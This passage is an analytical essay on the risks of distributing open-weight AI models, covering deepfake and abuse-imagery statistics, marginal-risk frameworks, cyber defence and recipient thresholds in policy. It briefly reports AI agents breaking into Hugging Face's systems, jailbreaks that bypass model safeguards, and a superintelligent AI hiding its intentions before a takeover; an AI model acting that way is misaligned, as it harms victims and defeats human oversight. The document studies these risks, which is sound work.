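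Casper told Pazzanese in an interview that a major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from existing AI laws. None of the AI-assisted cybercrimes described above is known to have come close to either threshold. NotPetya caused far more than $1 billion in damage, but a state carried it out without AI.

Casper predicted that the likely routes are biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which AI companies and government institutes already worry about most. Casper also predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This second prediction is broad, because it rules out little except closed models with good safeguards. If it is right, restricting the weights would not be enough to prevent the attack, since the attackers might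 use a closed model with poor safeguards.

The focus on these three kinds of attack may also be too narrow, because a bombing planned with a chatbot could kill more than 50 people and still fall outside the Belfer Center's predictions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Some evidence supports this. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the GAO reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in US cities. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram also told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago.

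Breaking Defense predicts that a first major attack would make heavy-handed regulation more likely, including restrictions on distributing models. A handful of attackers could then change who is allowed to hold model weights, even for models the attackers had never used.

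## Harms that grow with the number of people misusing a model

A student who uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate harms one person, or perhaps a few. A thousand people doing the same thing harm far more, although none of them comes close to causing a catastrophe. For harms like this, the total is roughly

number of misusers × average harm per misuser

Much fraud and harassment works the same way, and mass-produced propaganda may too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists scams and disinformation among the misuses of open models, but says the effects of these models are often hard to quantify. Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) are easier to count because many of them, and many of the tools for making them, are on public websites. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports since 2023 from nearly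 90 schools in 28 countries that students had used AI to make sexual images of classmates. There were at least 600 known victims, or about seven per school.

### The same damage from 10,000 people and from one

Suppose two models each have a million holders, and misuse of each causes 100,000 units of harm. With the first model, 10,000 holders cause 10 units each, while with the second, a single holder causes all 100,000. Now suppose each developer had given the weights to only half of its million holders, chosen at random.

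| | 10,000 people causing 10 units each | One person causing 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with a million holders | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm with half as many | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of any harm with half as many | Practically 100% | 50% |
| Likely result | Between 49,000 and 51,000 | Either 0 or 100,000 |

Halving the number of holders halves expected harm in both cases. With the first model, the reduction is almost guaranteed, because about 5,000 of the 10,000 misusers would not get the weights. With the second, any reduction depends entirely on whether the one misuser is excluded. If we knew only that a million holders would include one misuser on average, halving the number of holders would cut the chance of any harm from 63% to 39%.

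It makes more sense to judge a restriction on the first model by how many victims it would spare than by whether it keeps the chance of any harm below a limit. Every reduction in the number of misusers helps, yet a government that accepted at most a 1% chance of any harm could allow only one person to hold the first model, compared with 10,000 for the second.

The table assumes that people who don't get the weights do no harm. If half of the excluded misusers found an equally good model, halving the number of holders would reduce the total harm by only a quarter. The table also assumes that every misuser is a holder, which is often false for sexual deepfakes.

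### Deepfake models and their downloads

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, made one of the largest counts of tools for producing deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, they searched Civitai, a website where people share customised image models, for every model variant tagged "Celebrity", after checking that almost all such variants were meant to produce realistic pictures of real people. They found 34,439 variants, which people downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

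Four-fifths of the variants were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what an existing model produces. A person can make one on a good home computer from as few as 20 photographs of the target. The targets weren't all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake variants and found that 96% targeted women.

The 14.9 million downloads don't measure how many people misused the variants. The number of variants meant for sexual images is also unclear. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags out. The researchers didn't generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and couldn't count variants that people shared privately.

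The market has also changed since that total was counted. Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 posts from June to November that year in a deepfake community on 4chan, and found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August. The community's guides linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. That is far fewer than Civitai had hosted, though the count covers only one community's guides.

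Hawkins and colleagues also compared two families of open-weight image models. At the time, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion had about 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, and the most popular version of Flux, a newer model, had about 1.2 million. But 29% of the Flux variants in the sample were for deepfakes, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Flux also had more deepfake variants in total, 1,271 to 810, though it had been out for only about five months. The comparison is rough, because the sample included only variants with the base model's name in their titles. Still, the model with more downloads was probably not the one people were adapting for deepfakes faster.

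### Counts of child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, has counted AI-generated material since 2023. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

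If these figures cover the same kinds of material, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, while videos went from almost none to more than 40% of the total. The IWF also counts reports, each of which can contain many images. It received 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The growth in a single year was therefore 14% measured by items, 154% by reports and about 26,000% by videos.

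These figures measure what the charity found and recognised. According to Desmarais (2026) in Euronews, the 2025 items came from user reports, so unreported material is missing. Some AI images probably pass as real, because the IWF's analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only when they already know the victim it depicts. A rise in videos might come from more offenders or from the same offenders using better tools. The counts don't show how many people made the material or whether they used an open-weight model.

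Medeiros and colleagues report that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate such material, which is closer to a count of attempts. But these reports presumably came mostly from companies that can see what their users ask for, so they probably leave out people who run an open-weight model at home.

### A few toolmakers and many users

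The 34,439 variants on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts uploaded just one each and together contributed about 4% of the variants. The most active account uploaded 975, or less than 3%. Civitai would have had to act against hundreds of people to remove most of the supply.

The pattern was similar on MrDeepFakes, the largest public website for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 43,000 videos in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. Around 1,880 users had uploaded videos, and 657 of them had posted over 95% of the videos. One seller had replied to 531 requests for deepfakes, but the busiest sellers often posted the same generic advertisement, so most of those replies may not have led to a sale.

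Requests for deepfakes were less concentrated among a few people. More than 90% of the buyers on MrDeepFakes made only one public request. Civitai once let users offer small payments for custom images and models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) identified 323 such requests for depictions of real people, and the most active fifth of requesters made 56% of them. Only 24 of the requests were openly sexual, so the Civitai data is weaker evidence about sexual deepfakes than about deepfakes in general.

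Anonymity makes it hard to measure how much of the posting on 4chan comes from a few people. Ten named users wrote 66% of the posts by named users, but only about 3% of all posts in the community, because more than 95% were anonymous. A few people could have written a large share of the anonymous posts without anyone being able to tell.

A toolmaker's influence can extend well beyond their own posts, because a website can turn the tool into a service for people with no technical skill. Older face-swapping tools were difficult to use, but *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of deepfakes on 4chan, notes that commercial "nudify" services need only a photograph and a click. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that nudify apps in app stores had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Even allowing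 for repeat downloads, the apps reached far more people than the toolmakers could have served one by one.

Customers help these services grow. Many of the services pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in new users, and some let others build their own nudify sites on top of the service, according to an article from USENIX, a computing association. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,021 Reddit users who had posted referral links to such apps. These users posted links only 2.4 times each on average, so banning a few prolific promoters would have left most of the advertising in place.

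The customers of these services don't hold the weights. Suppose 10,000 people make deepfakes with their own copies of a model, and ten companies use the same model to serve 50,000 misusers each. That makes 510,000 misusers but only 10,010 holders. If half the individuals had never received the weights, there would be 5,000 fewer misusers, a drop of about 1%. Closing one company would remove 50,000, as long as its customers didn't go elsewhere.

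A closed model with weak safeguards can be misused by a great many people even though very few hold its weights. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines sexual images of real people that users of X made with Grok, a hosted model. NTIA notes that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 also came from a closed model. On 4chan, Grok and Stable Diffusion, an open model, each accounted for about an eighth of the mentions of models.

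### Teaching newcomers and closing websites

People who can't make deepfakes themselves don't often get them by asking on 4chan. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests received an image in a public reply. Some people may have received images privately, but many would have had to pay for a service or learn to make their own.

Posts that taught others or shared tools made up only 1.3% of the total, but of 71 named users who began posting deepfakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who wrote such posts. A few teachers may create many new misusers, or the keenest users may talk to everyone, including teachers, and would have learned anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, and it could follow only named users, who were a small minority.

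Even if a few people and websites supply everyone else, closing them down may not reduce harm. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used activity in other kinds of pornography on three other sites to estimate how much deepfake activity each would have had without the shutdown and the new law. Actual activity was at or above that estimate on all three.

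Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved to other sites. But on one of those sites the increase had begun before either event, and the researchers didn't compare the gains on the three sites with the loss on MrDeepFakes, so the total could have fallen even as the other sites grew. Their results are good evidence that closing one large site doesn't end the trade, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

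The nudify app that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Without the rewards, users had less reason to advertise the app, and some moved to other apps.

### When extra misusers add less harm

Multiplying the number of misusers by the average harm estimates total harm best when each misuser targets new victims. On MrDeepFakes, the ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while more than 40% of the people targeted appeared in only one. The 900th video of a film star may add less harm than the first video of someone with no public profile, even if both take the same effort to make. Misuse that spreads from celebrities to classmates and colleagues could therefore cause much more harm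 even if the number of videos stayed the same.

The number of misusers probably matters least for propaganda. NTIA reports that some researchers think the main obstacle to a disinformation campaign is getting people to see the material, not writing it. If they are right, a thousand propagandists with the same model would mostly compete for the same readers. A French agency's experience fits this view: it produced thousands of articles with Claude, and hardly anyone seems to have read them. NTIA also considers whether the volume of such material could overwhelm the platforms that try to keep it out. In that case more propagandists would matter, because each would make it easier for the others to get through.

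### When police and moderators can't keep up

NTIA also warns that open models could increase the scale of cyberattacks beyond what the police can respond to, and that producers of AI-generated abuse imagery could overwhelm both websites' safety teams and the authorities who process reports.

Suppose the police can investigate 1,000 fraudsters a year and stop each one after a single victim. Each fraudster they don't investigate finds five victims. With 1,000 fraudsters, there are 1,000 victims. If there are 2,000 fraudsters, the police can investigate only half of them, so doubling the number of fraudsters raises the number of victims sixfold, to 6,000.

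This also changes how much harm limiting distribution prevents. Cutting the number of fraudsters from 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent five-sixths of the harm, compared with half if each fraudster always did the same damage. Cutting it from 10,000 to 5,000 would prevent only about 54%, because the police would be overwhelmed either way. A restriction on distribution is therefore most valuable when it keeps the number of misusers close to what the authorities can handle.

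Delays make the problem worse over time. If a team can process 1,000 reports a month and receives 1,200, it has 2,400 waiting after a year, and a new report waits more than two months. Offenders may also notice that the police are catching a smaller share of them, which could tempt more people to offend.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has published warnings that AI-generated material is overwhelming investigators, including in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026), but its figures don't show that the number of AI reports is the cause. The IWF handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, up from 291,730 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of the 2025 reports, 491 (about 0.16%) included realistic AI material, and growth in such reports accounts for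 less than 2% of the overall increase.

But some reports take much longer than others. Investigators may have to work out whether a child in an image exists and needs rescuing, and realistic AI images make that harder. If each AI report took 50 times as long as an ordinary one, the 491 reports would take as much work as about 24,500 ordinary reports, or 8% of the charity's caseload. The police could then have less time to look for real children, even if AI images remained a tiny share of the material they receive.

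## When wide distribution helps defenders or adds little risk

Some people who misuse a model would have done the same harm with another one. Among a million people who download a model's weights, some will use them to find and fix security flaws. A release to a million people may therefore add much less harm than you would expect from the number of people, and in some conditions it could even reduce harm.

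### How to work out marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose six steps for assessing what open-weight models add to a risk and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state automates the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
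| Risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Several layers of security, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove images that victims report |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals using open models this way | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, and there are real victims |
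| Ease of new defences | Defenders can run the same models on their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse can move to small or encrypted platforms |

They concluded in early 2024 that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether Wikipedia has the same information.

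In its 2024 report, NTIA treats a risk from open weights as marginal, meaning additional, only if it is greater than the risk from similar closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already public. For example, a new open-weight model might write convincing phishing emails. That risk is not marginal if a hosted model will write equally good ones for anyone who asks, or if last year's open-weight model can write them too.

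Closed models with weak safeguards make open models look less risky by comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a criminal who depends on a jailbreak may lose it as soon as the provider discovers it.

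### When an equally capable model is already public

Suppose 100 malicious people have an open-weight model, and another developer publishes one that is no better. Even if all 100 download the new model, along with a million harmless people, there are still only 100 people who can do harm, and they can do no more than before.

A new model adds little risk only if it is no more useful to attackers than the models they can already get, and benchmark scores alone don't show that. A model with the same scores might refuse less, run on a smaller machine or cost less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28.

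Small improvements also add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, each looks almost harmless by comparison, but together they make attackers 2.6 times as effective. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, instead of with the latest rival, would show this growth.

NTIA says that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another one. One reason might be that if websites later took down the existing models, people could switch to the new one.

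These arguments don't apply to a model that can do something no public model can. Publishing it gives a new ability to every malicious person with the hardware to run it, so the number of holders matters. GLM-5.3 was such a model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model in that field.

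Even then, the release may mostly make the harm happen sooner. If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, attackers gain four months, which at 50 successful attacks a month means 200 extra attacks. A developer who expects a rival to publish soon can easily understate this harm, and if every developer reasons this way, the dangerous model comes out earlier than any of them expected.

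Marginal risk is also hard to measure before a release. NTIA points out that most research is on models already released, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after people have downloaded it.

### How far open models are behind

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before everyone can run an equally capable model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight models*.

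The estimates for general ability are similar. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The difference in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that this lag had grown slightly since October 2025, so open models were not catching up on everything. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from the previous December, a lag of six months.

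All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that rate, a gap measured as four months would really be nearly eight. However, the private benchmarks might overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese open models through outside companies, some of which may run them badly.

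The lag can also change suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match them. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 did so about five months later because, like Mythos Preview, it can build a complete attack on its own. Epoch's figure of six or seven months suggests GLM-5.3 was not quite there, since it would put the model level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out.

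### What defenders can do with the weights

More testers find more flaws in a program, but only up to a point. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 100 independent testers have a 63% chance of finding it between them, and 500 have more than a 99% chance. Another 500 add almost nothing. A few hundred well-chosen defenders might therefore be enough for software that everyone uses. But only a company's own staff can check its private code, so each additional company with a good model can fix flaws that no outsider would have looked for.

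People who hold the weights can also test the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of safety research need the weights, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the provider has retired it. AISI uses open weights in some of its research. Here too, the benefit probably comes more from a few skilled groups than from large numbers of downloads.

Defenders also benefit from the privacy of running a model locally, for instance when they investigate a break-in. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The article also describes Antares, a set of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for flaws, and Shieldstral, an open-weight filter from Mistral that screens text and images.

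Hosted models can do much of this work, so defenders often need access to a good model rather than its weights. But providers have trouble telling defenders from attackers. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, asking a model to find a flaw isn't necessarily misuse, and a filter strict enough to stop criminals will probably also block some security staff. Defenders who have the weights can use the model without first convincing a provider that they aren't attackers.

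Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems built to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated. Delangue is right that defensive software is as easy to copy as a model's weights, but someone has to install it and act on what it finds, and many organisations have nobody to do that.

### When does better defence outweigh more attacks?

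A simple model shows what public release has to achieve:

losses = attacks × share not stopped

All the numbers in the table are invented, and they count successful attacks in a year.

| Who has the weights | Attacks | Share stopped | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer only | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| The developer and vetted defenders | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Everyone | 100 | 90% | 10 |

Giving the model to vetted defenders halves the losses, from 8 to 4. Publishing the weights strengthens the defence further, but losses rise to 10 because there are ten times as many attacks and the share that gets through falls only from 40% to 10%. Public release would lead to fewer losses than vetted release only if defenders stopped more than 96% of the attacks, and to fewer than keeping the weights private only if they stopped more than 92%.

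The answer depends heavily on how many attacks the release adds. If public release led to 30 attacks instead of 100, it would leave three losses and be the best choice. If criminals had already stolen the model, there might be 100 attacks whatever the developer did, with 40 losses under vetted release and 10 under public release. So the case for publishing is strongest when attackers have the model and most defenders don't.

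The vetted row assumes that no partner is malicious or leaks the weights. The model also treats every successful attack as equally bad, which is more reasonable for ransomware than for attacks that could kill thousands of people. And it leaves out the time defenders need to improve, though they can't go from stopping 20% of attacks to stopping 90% on the day they get the weights.

### Patches and vaccines

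Defenders of software have an important advantage because a developer who has fixed a flaw can copy the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders can watch their own systems from the inside, which helps them get more out of the same model than an attacker can.

But a fix protects only the computers that have it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched. Organisations often have to test a patch before installing it, in case it crashes something, and many patches require them to shut systems down for a while.

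A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Working that out used to take rare expertise, but Anthropic found that AI has largely removed the need for it. Its researchers gave 21 security patches for the core of Windows to the model Mythos Preview, which produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes. It eventually built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, each in under six hours. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some attacks when the researchers turned off their safeguards.

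Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same. The developers can't stop anyone from reading the code, so they would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update.

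In biology, the delay is much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but giving people the doses took many more months.

Wide distribution also helps defenders less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Every organisation has to secure its own computers, but relatively few laboratories develop vaccines and tests, so a developer could check most of them and give them access. To use invented numbers again, if publishing a model raised the number of attempted biological attacks from 10 to 20, but raised the share that defenders stop only from 50% to 55%, successful attacks would rise from five to nine.

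Biology has a defence that software lacks: an attacker still needs the skill and equipment to make the pathogen. This reduces the number of attacks, but does little to limit the harm if one succeeds.

### The flaws of autumn 2026

In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives them a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, because they could let an attacker run code on a server. Details leaked before the fixes were ready, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency patches. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

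*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) covers eight sets of flaws and incidents from about a week, including problems in PHP and in GitLab, which many companies use to store and build their software. Somebody also posted details of flaws in the Linux operating system in the wrong group chat. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but people still have to keep them secret until a fix is ready, and that seems to have failed at least twice in a few days.

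Defenders may have very little time once a flaw is public. Attackers began using a flaw in GitLab one day after its disclosure, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026). The flaw let them read files on a company's server without logging in.

A sudden rise in reported flaws can be good or bad news. If defenders found and fixed flaws that had been there for years, the software is now safer. If attackers were finding the same flaws at the same time, or learned about them from the announcements, some victims were worse off for a while. We can't tell from the number of flaws alone which effect was larger.

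There is also better evidence that AI helps defenders than that wide distribution does. OpenAI credited frontier AI, presumably a closed model, with finding the PHP flaws. The largest known number of flaws came from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software without needing the weights. There is no comparable figure for flaws that defenders have fixed with open-weight models, although people who run a model privately have no reason to report what they find.

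### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the PHP flaws came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence of serious new harm. The people who had predicted a disaster seemed to have been wrong.

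In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after what some people called Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument but admitted to being nervous about it. "Fine" no longer seemed quite the right word to Lambert, who now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and turbulent change in how it works. Lambert still thought people would muddle through, and that open models helped balance attackers and defenders.

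Lambert also gives a reason why harm might lag behind capability. Epoch's Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website that the attacker has set up, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps. As Lambert was writing, reports came out that billions of dollars had been stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert didn't treat this as strong evidence either way, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help.

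A quiet month is weak evidence, though. Criminals need time to build a new model into their methods, and companies may not discover a break-in for months. If Epoch's estimate of the lag is right, GLM-5.3 was also somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so its release was not a full test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Defenders had also spent months using Mythos Preview to fix flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, a head start they would not have had in April.

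Cybercrime depends on many different jobs, and Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single one of them holds it back. A private model that is fairly good at all of them could therefore change cybercrime more than a brilliant model that finds rare flaws. If Saxe is right, the damage may show up as a gradual increase in ordinary crime, which would be easy for people expecting a disaster to miss.

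### Harms that society can answer afterwards

Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the best time to act depends on whether a small harm will come before the large one. People dislike making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, but react strongly once it has begun. Alexander therefore thinks campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first sign of trouble would mean acting too late.

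Alexander expects no warning before a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. But he thinks that if hackers used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects a warning even with bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in non-state attacks, according to Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks, is zero, and he argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments ban open weights.

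The strongest objection, in Alexander's view, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack between the small improvement and the enormous one. If AI-assisted attacks happen once every five years on average, and AI takes one year to get from the first stage to the second, there is an 82% chance that the year passes without a warning. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With two attacks a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%.

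Alexander also expects hacking to alarm governments before biology does. But a government alarmed by hacking might restrict only models that are good at hacking, and leave a model that is better at biology unrestricted.

A more serious problem is that the model behind the first attack stays in circulation even if a ban stops the next release. This matters less if progress is gradual, as Alexander assumes, because that model is then the one that doubled the deaths, not the one that multiplied them by a thousand. But if a single release makes a large jump, as Mythos Preview did in hacking, the first warning could come from a model already capable of something much worse. Alexander's argument is therefore fairly convincing for hacking, where defenders can keep fixing flaws after the model is out, but in biology it depends on progress staying gradual.

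### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can try to let defenders benefit from a model before more attackers can use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI gave vetted security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Z.AI said it delayed publication because the model is good at finding and exploiting flaws.

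The invented numbers from earlier show why a head start could help. Suppose a developer publishes a model immediately, and there are 100 attacks spread evenly over the year. If defenders stop 60% of attacks in the first three months and 90% after that, 10 attacks succeed in the first three months and 7.5 in the rest of the year, for a total of 17.5. Now suppose vetted defenders get the model three months before everyone else and fix enough flaws that 90% of attacks fail from the day of publication. Only 2.5 attacks occur in the three months before publication, and one succeeds. Another 7.5 succeed in the rest of the year, for a total of 8.5.

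Two weeks is probably long enough for skilled partners to find many flaws, but not for most organisations to test and install the fixes. Safeguards are less useful than a head start if the developer will publish the weights anyway. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in that comparison.

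Giving some defenders a head start puts the others at a disadvantage. According to the journalists Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen, Z.AI argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, as well as to a few companies with closed models. Z.AI had a commercial reason to say so, but the problem is real. Volunteers maintain a lot of the software that large companies depend on, and an AI developer choosing partners may never have heard of them.

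Defenders outside the group still benefit when the partners fix software that everyone uses. A small hospital gets the same Windows update as a bank. But nobody in the group will check the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital, and the contractor may not get a model good enough to check it until the day criminals get it too. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes and would fit on three of the $40,000 chips. A small security firm or a criminal gang might be able to afford that.

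## Numerical thresholds in law and policy

A government that wants special rules for widely distributed models has to define "widely". It could set a recipient threshold, a number of recipients above which a model counts as widely available. The United States considered this in 2024.

### The 2024 US consultation

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these models, roughly, as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. It did not define "widely available".

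NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and accepted replies until 27 March. In question 1(c), it asked whether "level of distribution" should define wide availability and, if so, at what level it should presume a model to be widely available. Its examples were 10,000 entities, a million entities and open publication. It asked anyone who disagreed with this approach to propose another definition.

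The examples mix two kinds of test. One is whether the number of entities holding the weights reaches 10,000 or a million, which can only be counted after the weights have been distributed. The other is whether the weights were openly published, which can be established before anyone downloads them. The two tests can give different results. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads soon after its release, so it would have fallen short of a million entities even if every download had been a separate holder, although anyone with an internet connection could get it.

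### How people answered

The fullest alternative came from Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models. Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, rejected defining "widely available" by the number of downloads or the number of organisations offering the files. He proposed borrowing from the US tax authority's rules for when an organisation has made a document "widely available". Under the IRS rules, the number of people who read the document doesn't matter, but the organisation must tell people that it exists and how to download it, provide an exact copy, and let anyone have it without a fee or special equipment.

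Castro also considered gated models, which users must ask permission to download. He would count a gated model as widely available if a website approves every request automatically, but not if the developer reviews requests and grants only some. By this test, LLaMA became widely available only when it leaked.

This definition is much easier to apply than a count, since an official can check it by trying to download the model. But a developer could approve every request by hand and claim that the model was not widely available. If NTIA copied the IRS conditions exactly, a developer could also avoid the definition by charging a dollar for the weights.

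Meta wanted to consider both the type of release and the type of model, and pointed to guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The guidance sorts models by how advanced they are and releases by how open they are, then recommends precautions for each combination. Meta suggested that "widely available" might mean only the most advanced models with open access. An old model that millions of people had downloaded would then not be "widely available", which is an odd use of the words. But this approach is a better way to choose which releases need extra precautions than counting how many people have the weights, because it takes into account what the model can do.

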